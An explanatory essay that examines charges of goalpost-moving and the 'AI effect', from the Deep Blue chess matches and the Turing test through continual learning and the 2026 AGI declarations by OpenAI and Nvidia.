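# Goalpost-moving, the AI effect and how to test claims that AI lacks a missing ingredient

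## What do the two sides accuse each other of?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess or proving a theorem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability, though companies and researchers define it differently. Critics who doubt that AGI is close often name an ability AGI would need that machines lack. When a machine later seems to gain that ability, optimists accuse the critics of moving the goalposts. The critics answer that the optimists have mistaken a good test result for the ability behind it.

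Both accusations appeared in the argument about chess computers. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost the opening game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue but went on to win the match. A New York Times story on the reactions, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, quoted Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. Simon was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, because it recognised useless moves and dropped them, as a human player does. The philosopher John Searle called this baloney. In chess both players see everything and every position has a best move, so Searle thought a machine that wins at it matters no more than a pocket calculator that adds faster than its owner. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had once considered chess a creative pursuit, like music and literature. Now he said, "I used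 to think chess required thought," and reserved only music and literature for humans. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, wondered what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go, or a tax form that survives an audit.

Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, a year after the AI researcher Drew McDermott had told his students that such a win was many years off. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) complained that people were rushing to deny that the machine had any intelligence. He agreed that it had very little, because it was so narrow that it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that a machine which searches "blindly" through millions of moves cannot be intelligent. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of steps that are not themselves intelligent,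 and that this also applies to the neurons in a grandmaster's brain.

Hofstadter and McDermott both compared chess computers to aeroplanes but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said a machine can play chess without deep thought, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott said that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. Hofstadter compared thinking to flapping, which is one way of getting a result, whereas McDermott compared it to flight itself. Much of the later quarrel depends on the choice between these comparisons, which no further chess result could have settled.

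People also disagreed about why Deep Blue won. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two explanations. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation and called computers "really quite dumb". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since 1996, which let it look ahead only a fraction of a move further, so most of the improvement had to come from better chess knowledge. They also wanted future systems to teach themselves from published games and their own analyses. According to a passage in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a 1997 exchange on the Humanist mailing list, Deep Blue did not learn about its opponent as it played. Critics today make a similar complaint about much more capable machines.

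### The accusations and the claim behind them

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Goalpost-moving is changing the standard for success after somebody has met it, so that the person who set it never has to give up the original claim. Hofstadter's remark about chess is a clear example of the AI effect but not a good one of goalpost-moving, since he announced that he had been wrong. To show that someone moved the goalposts, an accuser needs to know what that person asked for both before and after the machine succeeded.

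In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptics would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the version with an external force. Aaronson conceded that he had been wrong and attacked the "shell game" of people who say nobody ever doubted AI could achieve its latest feat, then name the next feat it must achieve.

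The accusation is often harder to check. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Häggström (2026) reports in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that within a week a fellow researcher told him AI cannot be creative, because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström called this goalpost-moving, but he did not record what the colleague had asked of AI before the proof. His stronger objection is that a mathematical question takes years to become famous, and AI has done independent research in mathematics for less than one year, so no present system could pass the test however creative it was.

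On the critics' side, Marcus accepts the mathematical results but disputes what people infer from them. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he called the proof amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. He had made the accusation more precisely a month earlier in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), after OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results. The system might be a step toward AGI, or it might exploit the fact that a computer can check proofs automatically, in which case its skill might not carry over to anything else. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the method for outsiders to tell which.

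A missing-ingredient claim underlies many of these quarrels. It has four parts: AI lacks a specific ability, general intelligence needs that ability, current methods will not supply it, and AI will not gain it soon. The third part is about methods and the fourth is about time.

### How each part can fail

A critic of a robot that folds laundry badly might claim that it cannot sense how hard it is gripping, that good folding requires this sense, that better cameras and more practice will never provide it, and that engineers will need at least ten years to develop it. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other three are true.

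| Part | The critic's claim | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The robot has no sense of grip. | The newest model has pressure-sensitive fingers, which took engineers fifteen years to develop. The critic had tried an older model. |
| Need | Good folding needs a sense of grip. | The robot learns to fold well by sight and still cannot tell how hard it is gripping. |
| Method | Better cameras and more practice will not supply it. | After twelve years of both, the robot can judge its grip from the creases in the cloth, and its folding becomes good. |
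| Delay | It will take at least ten years to develop. | A company invents a suitable fingertip sensor next spring. |

In chess, an AI optimist was wrong about what machines needed to succeed. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade. According to The Spokesman-Review, he later admitted that he had expected machines to match people through human-like selectivity, and had not foreseen how much brute force would achieve.

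The parts also require different evidence. An experiment can show that today's systems lack the ingredient. Showing that general intelligence needs it requires an argument about what general intelligence is, and a machine that manages without it would show that it isn't needed. The claims about method and delay are predictions, and showing that the ingredient is absent doesn't by itself give any reason to believe them.

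### Necessary, sufficient and indicative abilities

An ability is necessary for general intelligence if nothing can be generally intelligent without it, and sufficient if anything that has it must be generally intelligent. It is indicative if having it only makes general intelligence more likely. For example, oxygen is necessary for a fire, and smoke is indicative of one.

The best-known test in the field, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, has several readings that are easily confused. In the game, a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to pick out the computer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing took success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because an intelligent machine might play badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also describes weaker readings, on which a pass is evidence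 that later findings can overturn, or simply raises the probability that the machine is intelligent. On the probabilistic reading, many long games against expert judges are much stronger evidence than one short game against a novice.

The usual objection to the "sufficient" reading is Blockhead, an imaginary creature invented by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead behaves exactly like a person, but only by looking up each response in a table that somebody wrote in advance. If Blockhead isn't intelligent, then behaviour alone cannot guarantee intelligence. Nobody could build such a table. McDermott later calculated that one covering a conversation of just fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. This rules out passing the test with a look-up table, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not rule out a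 more practical way of passing without intelligence.

A little arithmetic shows what happens to a sign when somebody finds such a way. Suppose a person in 1990 gives a certain machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would beat the world chess champion with probability 0.9, and any other machine with probability 0.1. If the machine wins, Bayes' rule gives

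0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5,

so the win lifts her estimate from 10% to 50%. Now suppose she learns that fast search lets machines without general intelligence win with probability 0.9 too. The same sum comes to 0.1, and the win tells her nothing. She can therefore downgrade chess in good faith after seeing how Deep Blue works. She should also admit that she had overrated the sign, and be less confident about the next one she picks.

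Many disputes arise because people treat a sign of general intelligence as sufficient proof of it. Optimists do this when they take a high score as proof, and critics do it when they promise in advance to be convinced by a single feat. A related mistake is to treat a necessary ability as sufficient. If a critic says that AGI needs planning, and a machine then learns to plan, the critic can consistently deny that the machine is AGI, because the claim never meant that planning was enough. But the critic can no longer give the lack of planning as a reason for doubt. If a critic loses one such reason after another and never becomes less doubtful, others may suspect that the doubt never depended much on those reasons.

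### What it means for a language model to learn

Most of today's missing-ingredient claims concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a huge web of simple units whose connections each have a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them over a vast amount of text until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and do tasks. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explained that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

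The model can still adapt to material in its context window without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The window holds the text the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far and any documents the user adds. Some models have room for one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Transformer put two million at about 25 novels. A model shown three invoices in an unfamiliar format can usually produce a fourth. It loses this ability once the invoices leave the window, unless the software around the model saves notes and loads them again later.

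Continual learning means making lasting improvements from experience while in use, as an employee does over the first months in a job. The obvious method is to keep adjusting the network's weights, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network knew before. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago. They can reduce it by mixing old data with the new, or by adding a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, which works for modest updates but not for large new skills.

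People disagree about whether an AI's weights have to change for it to count as learning. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes a mistake on Monday, saves the correction in a file, reads the file on Tuesday and never makes the mistake again. Transformer would not count this as learning, and compared such systems to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Anyone who cares only about the quality of the bookkeeping may see no difference. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as learning, a critic can dismiss a successful system by saying that notes are not real learning, and an optimist can claim that a file of notes matches everything an employee learns in a year.

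The four parts help sort the positions people have taken. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck to general intelligence and will last for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect answered the claim of delay by saying that the problem is probably easier than it seems. The researcher Nathan Lambert rejected the claim about method, arguing that continued scaling, meaning more computation and data, will produce a result indistinguishable from the way humans learn. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected the algorithms to need a major update but thought the solution was only three to five big papers away.

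Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, accepts more of the critics' case than any of these three. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and argued that agents must keep learning from their own experience. But he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a different algorithm. Sutton and Lambert are both hopeful about continual learning, but they disagree completely about where it will come from.

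### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A sound missing-ingredient claim would put a ceiling on any such forecast, because AGI cannot arrive before everything it needs is in place. Suppose a forecaster gives continual learning a 30% chance of arriving by 2029. If she is certain that AGI needs it, her probability of AGI by 2029 cannot exceed 30%. If she is only 80% sure, and treats the two questions as independent, the ceiling is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. Doubt about whether AGI needs an ingredient can therefore change a forecast as much as technical progress does.

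Whether AGI requires continual learning also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means the full range of human cognitive abilities, the requirement is true almost by definition, because continual learning is one of those abilities. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Evidence can answer whether such work requires continual learning or whether a long context window and good notes would be enough. The definition also has financial consequences. Under an agreement of October 2025, described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a panel of experts must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and the announcement affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

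The 30% in the example is the hardest number to choose. A forecaster could start from how earlier claims of this kind turned out, but only if critics actually named necessary abilities in the past and machines acquired them.

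## Did critics redefine intelligence each time a machine succeeded?

By about 1970, long before a computer could beat a world chess champion, AI researchers were joking that their field lost part of its subject every time it succeeded. Writers still quote these jokes as evidence that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine gains a new ability, though some of the jokes were about something else.

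### The sayings behind the charge

The earliest known version comes from the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who called AI a name for the "problems which we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, he made the remark in 1970, and the AI researcher Donald Michie printed it the following year. Rapaport points out in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* that, by this definition, a problem stops being AI once somebody knows how to solve it.

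Raphael was describing how researchers label their own work, and those labels did change. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the example of computer algebra. Programs that factorise polynomials or find integrals began as AI, but researchers made such good progress that the work became part of the study of algorithms, without any critic having to change his mind.

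In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter quoted Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on user interfaces, as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler corrected the wording in his *CV* to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and dated it to about 1970. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. This is the AI effect as defined earlier. Hofstadter's misquotation, the version most people repeat, is closer to Raphael's remark about a field and its name than to Tesler's claim about people.

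Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in 1979 that a "chorus of critics" greeted each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that it wasn't thinking. She also described an "odd paradox" in which useful programs were absorbed into the trades that used them, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks offered an explanation in 2002, saying that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as "just computation". On his account, a machine loses its reputation when people learn how it works rather than when it succeeds, and the explanation of how Deep Blue worked was public from the start.

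All these people worked in AI or wrote its history, and none of the sayings names a critic who changed a standard. The sayings are also poorly sourced. Three well-known books attribute "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" to John McCarthy, who coined the term artificial intelligence, but the earliest attribution to him that O'Toole could find dates from October 2011, after his death.

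### What Hofstadter wrote before and after

Hofstadter included Tesler's saying in the same book as his own failed forecast about chess. He has since talked about machine intelligence for more than forty years, so readers can compare his standards over time.

In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought programs might eventually beat everyone at chess, but they would be generally intelligent rather than just chess players, and as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game, he suggested, because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He called this speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

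In other words, Hofstadter treated unbeatable chess as sufficient for general intelligence. Deep Blue played superbly but could not talk about poetry or anything else. He could either call it generally intelligent or give up the link between chess and general intelligence. His own 1979 example favoured the second choice, because it described how a generally intelligent program would behave, and Deep Blue behaved nothing like that. He gave up the link in February 1996, after Deep Blue had won one game and fifteen months before it won a match.

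Hofstadter's new dividing line, music, is easier to criticise. He told a reporter, in a story that ran in The Spokesman-Review, that chess, which he had once ranked with music, lacks the mortality, resignation and joy that music deals with. In *Sounds Like Bach* (copy at Outlook India), he recalled that his 1979 book had dismissed as "grotesque" the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written. Then in spring 1995 he found a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope, and played it through several times "with mounting confusion and surprise". So he reserved music for humans less than a year after a program had shaken his confidence about it. Roughly a quarter of a century after the book, he still saw "no clear resolution" and had not decided that composing in Chopin's style needs no creativity.

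A 2013 profile of Douglas Hofstadter, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, quotes him as saying "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He wanted to know whether the machine revealed anything about how people play. That is a standard for a science of the mind, and he had distanced himself from mainstream AI almost as soon as he entered it. But the remark gives no hint that he had once expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent.

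With language models, Hofstadter did the reverse of what Tesler described. He kept his standard for meaning and accepted that a machine was meeting it. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he wondered why his own sentences had meaning when the program's had none. He concluded that symbols gain meaning when they consistently track things in the world, an idea he discussed at length in his 1979 book. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, he applied this idea to ChatGPT. He said the chatbot still produced nonsense, including a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). But he also said its words now tracked the world so well that he had to grant them meaning, and with it ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness.

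The concession upset Hofstadter. In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, he lists chess, Go, translation and poetry among the successes that ended his belief that machines would not become much smarter than people any time soon. He had been a prominent critic of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT.

Hofstadter was surprised partly because he had assumed that loops were an essential ingredient of deep thinking, and signals in these networks travel only from input to output. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he concluded that he had been naive. A reader there suggested a different explanation, citing a 2020 paper which showed that some networks of this type are mathematically equivalent to ones with loops. A language model also takes each word it produces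 back in as input. If the reader is right, Hofstadter could have been correct that thinking needs loops but wrong that the machines lacked them.

### How others took Deep Blue's success

On 10 May 1997, the day before Deep Blue won the deciding game, a New York Times editorial asked what was still uniquely human. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes the editors' suggestions in *Higher Games*, a 2007 essay in MIT Technology Review: creativity, intuition, consciousness, aesthetic or moral judgement, courage, "or even the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue". The editors admitted that nobody knew whether such things were beyond machines, "but it is nice to think that they are", and Dennett asked why it was nice. The editorial closely fits Tesler's account of the motive, since the editors were openly looking for something to set people apart, but it doesn't show that they had previously thought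 chess did so.

*How Hard Is Chess*, a 1997 essay in Time, has the same gap. The writer said Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot and compared it to a calculator. People need a mind to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic can be done without one. The writer conceded that machines now did things "we thought could be done only by minds", but the essay doesn't say who "we" were or whether the writer was among them.

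Searle had never accepted the test. Besides complaining that chess is trivial, he told the Times that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. He had already argued against mechanical thought in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. His view didn't depend on how well a machine played, so he can't have moved a goalpost when Deep Blue won, but no feat of play could have refuted him either. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, takes a similar position. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer in the 1840s, said it could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The essay concludes that each new feat shows that humans have got better at giving orders, a conclusion that would apply equally to any feat.

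After the first match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's forecast had been "thoroughly disproved", since Deep Blue couldn't even say what checkmate is. But he thought the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about his real theme, the power of abstraction, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weakness and exploiting it. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program overcame that power at chess. The next version of Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. Davis didn't have to revise his claim, because he had already exempted it from such a result, but he had counted Kasparov's victory as evidence for the claim while refusing to count a defeat as evidence against it.

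Other people raised their opinion of the machine. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov wrote that he got his first glimpse of artificial intelligence when Deep Blue offered him a pawn in the first game of their 1996 match. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Monroe Newborn, an early chess programmer, argued that programs like Deep Blue are thinking when they play. Stanford University announced him in October 1997 as one of the speakers at a symposium on computer chess.

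### The Turing test after a machine passed it

Chess was never an official test of intelligence, but Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He asked instead whether an interrogator would be wrong as often when a computer took part as when the players were a man and a woman. He predicted that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted, as The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* recounts, that people would by then have no qualms about describing computers as thinking.

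Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with a human and a machine competing side by side. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. An interrogator exchanged messages with both on a split screen for up to five minutes and then picked the human. Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. They told some of the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also play a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually replies in fewer than five words. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

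They analysed 1,023 games. The table gives the percentage in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

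A machine passed if its score was not significantly below 50%, the level that guessing would produce. Both models passed with the persona. The criterion is easier to meet in a small study, because with fewer games it is harder to show that a machine did worse than chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both scored below 50% on Prolific, but not significantly, so they met the criterion in that group. GPT-4.5's result with the persona did not depend on this leniency, because it scored significantly above 50% in both groups, meaning that interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person.

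Turing predicted that by 2000 machines would fool interrogators 30% of the time, a much lower bar than the one in this experiment. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met his threshold even without the persona, and ELIZA came close on Prolific.

Researchers repeated the game in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model passed by a criterion the researchers had registered in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

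The interrogators in San Diego and on Prolific rarely asked the kinds of questions Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. One of the most reliable reasons for a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the biggest obstacle to seeming human. So the content of the test has changed without anyone rewriting its rules, because judges now have different ideas about what gives a machine away.

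Scientific American complained that the 2025 result "barely made the news" and presented this as an example of people raising the standard whenever AI meets it. But the magazine names nobody who accepted the test before 2025 and rejected it afterwards. Many critics had rejected it decades earlier. Keith Gunderson in 1964 and Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford in 1995 objected that human judges are too easy to fool. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Block published the argument behind Blockhead in 1981. By 2009 one catalogue of the debate contained more than 800 claims and counter-arguments.

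The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is a recent example. She allows that in 1950 a computer that could hold an open-ended conversation would have looked like very good evidence of thinking. But she argues that the Turing test requires only simulating conversation, and that ELIZA had made this apparent by 1966. Given "You hate me", ELIZA would reply "What makes you think I hate you?", and because it played a psychotherapist, it needed little knowledge of the world. ELIZA is weak support for her argument, because interrogators in 2025 usually saw through it. However, her distinction between simulating a conversation and meaning something by it doesn't depend on ELIZA, and she held a similar view of language models before any of them passed the test. In 2021 she and her co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for them.

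### Do ordinary people shift their standards?

Most people never publish a standard that anyone could check. In research published in 2023, the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested experimentally whether people's standards shift. They first divided 20 human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and those people thought distinctively human, such as humour, personality and beliefs. In the main experiment, as described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Further experiments brought the total to nearly 5,000 participants.

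Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", but they found something different from what Tesler described. After reading about AI, their participants rated the traits they thought machines lacked as more essential. They did not rate logic, memory or language as any less essential, so these shared abilities fell only relative to the other traits.

The ratings were also about being human rather than being intelligent. A person can think humour is central to human life and still consider a humourless machine highly intelligent. The experiments compared separate groups shortly after they read an article, so we can't tell from them whether anyone's view changed permanently. They took place before ChatGPT became widely known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

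Later research is mixed. *Moving the Goal Posts* found that after ChatGPT's release, art forums on Reddit and reviews on Artnet placed more weight on criteria that don't apply to AI. New people joining the forums could produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. But in the paper's preregistered experiment, participants who had first judged an AI-made sculpture then gave such criteria more weight when they judged a human-made one. By contrast, the developmental psychologist Pilyoung, in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, summarises a 2024 study in which people who had seen ChatGPT at work began to doubt that the human mind is unique, even in its capacity to feel, and didn't find another trait to set it apart.

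### Counting the documented cases

Three situations are easy to confuse. One person may change a standard, new critics may replace old ones, or a critic may never have held the standard. Sorting the people above who dismissed a test or a success gives the following count.

| What happened | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One person changed a standard | Hofstadter on chess | 1 |
| A new voice offered new grounds, with no earlier standard on record | The New York Times editorial and the Time essay of 1997 | 2 |
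| The critic had never held the standard | Searle, Gunderson, Block, Hayes and Ford (counted together), Bender | 5 |

Hofstadter announced his change, so none of the eight is a case of someone quietly replacing a standard to avoid admitting a mistake. The middle row is the least certain because an old article by either writer could move the case to another row. The count also favours consistent critics, because philosophers publish their objections decades ahead, where they are easy to check, while changes of position in casual conversation leave no record. Whether a change like Hofstadter's was justified is a separate question. Critics who put dated predictions in writing, as Gary Marcus has done, can be checked more strictly.

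Critics can seem to move the goalposts even if none of them ever changes a standard. Suppose that in 1990 ten critics each name a different ability that machines lack, and each sticks to it. When a machine wins at chess, the chess critic concedes and goes quiet, and newspapers call the critic who named translation. When machines can translate, newspapers call the one who named poetry. To an optimist following the news, "the critics" seem to have demanded something new each time. McCorduck described roughly this kind of turnover in a comment for the website Edge. The dispute over whether machines can think was heated through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, McCorduck wrote, and then faded, partly because the intellectuals who had cared most about it had grown too old to ask the question with any conviction.

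## Have companies and optimists lowered the bar for AGI?

Someone who has promised AGI can avoid admitting failure by lowering the standard until an existing machine meets it. Critics say AI companies and their admirers have done this. Checking the charge requires a record of what each speaker said would count as AGI at different times, and it helps to know what they stood to gain.

AGI has never had one agreed definition. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, in a discussion of international security. His definition, quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, required machines to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, and in February 2023 it also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *The Five Stages of AGI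 Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dates his own definition to May 2023 and says that it was approved by Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, researchers who helped popularise the term.

| Date | Source of the definition | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | Machines that rival the brain and can fill almost any industrial or military role that needs human intelligence |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
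| February 2023 | OpenAI | Systems "generally smarter than humans" |
| May 2023 | Marcus | Flexible, general intelligence, at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's |
| 2023 | OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| February 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Adequate conversation, plus expert-level performance in several fields |
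| March 2026 | Podcaster Lex Fridman, in an interview with Jensen Huang | An AI that can start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion |

Marcus complains that there has been "mission creep" since February 2023, and his first example is the charter's economic definition. But the charter is almost five years older than the wording it supposedly replaced. Its definition also isn't clearly easier to satisfy, since it requires machines to outperform people, while Marcus requires only that they be comparable. His better objection is that a company could meet the charter's definition by building a separate narrow system for every job, without making anything general.

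### What the contract with Microsoft said

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of this agreement. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Marcus called this financial test absurd because, by that measure, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago.

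This was a change from the charter, at least in the contract, but it did not make AGI easier to declare. OpenAI would gain from an early declaration, and the profit test made that harder, because Microsoft's rights would last until OpenAI could earn enough to pay its early investors in full. That is a sensible payment term, but it does not measure intelligence, since a system would pass or fail based on how much money it made, however brilliant or narrow it was.

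The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft changed who would certify AGI, giving the job to an expert panel. Less depended on the panel's decision than the old clause implied, because the agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including, as Scientific American noted, any built after AGI. But those rights would stay exclusive only until AGI, and according to the newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would also stop then. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

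The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this.

### The declarations of September 2026

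OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause disappeared. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the phrase quoted in that headline. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left others to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that no contract depended on the word any more and, in a passage quoted by Siegler, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

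In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that he and others at OpenAI used to imagine a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This standard requires most people to agree rather than everyone, and Brockman was guessing what most people would think. Like Hofstadter with chess, he was open about changing his mind.

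But he did not explain how Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Tech Trenches noticed that the launch materials left out GDPval, a test OpenAI had created to measure performance on economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high score would have been some evidence that Astra met the charter's definition, but not proof, since GDPval uses one-off tasks rather than jobs that last for months.

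Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier declarations by Huang, including one he made to Fridman in March. Roytburg writes that Huang defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Fridman had proposed that measure. Huang did not mention it in September, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that an AI building such a company was still "a hypothetical". Between the March and September declarations, according to TechSpot, Huang told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone. He was inconsistent about whether the term mattered, but none of these reports shows that he once held a stricter definition.

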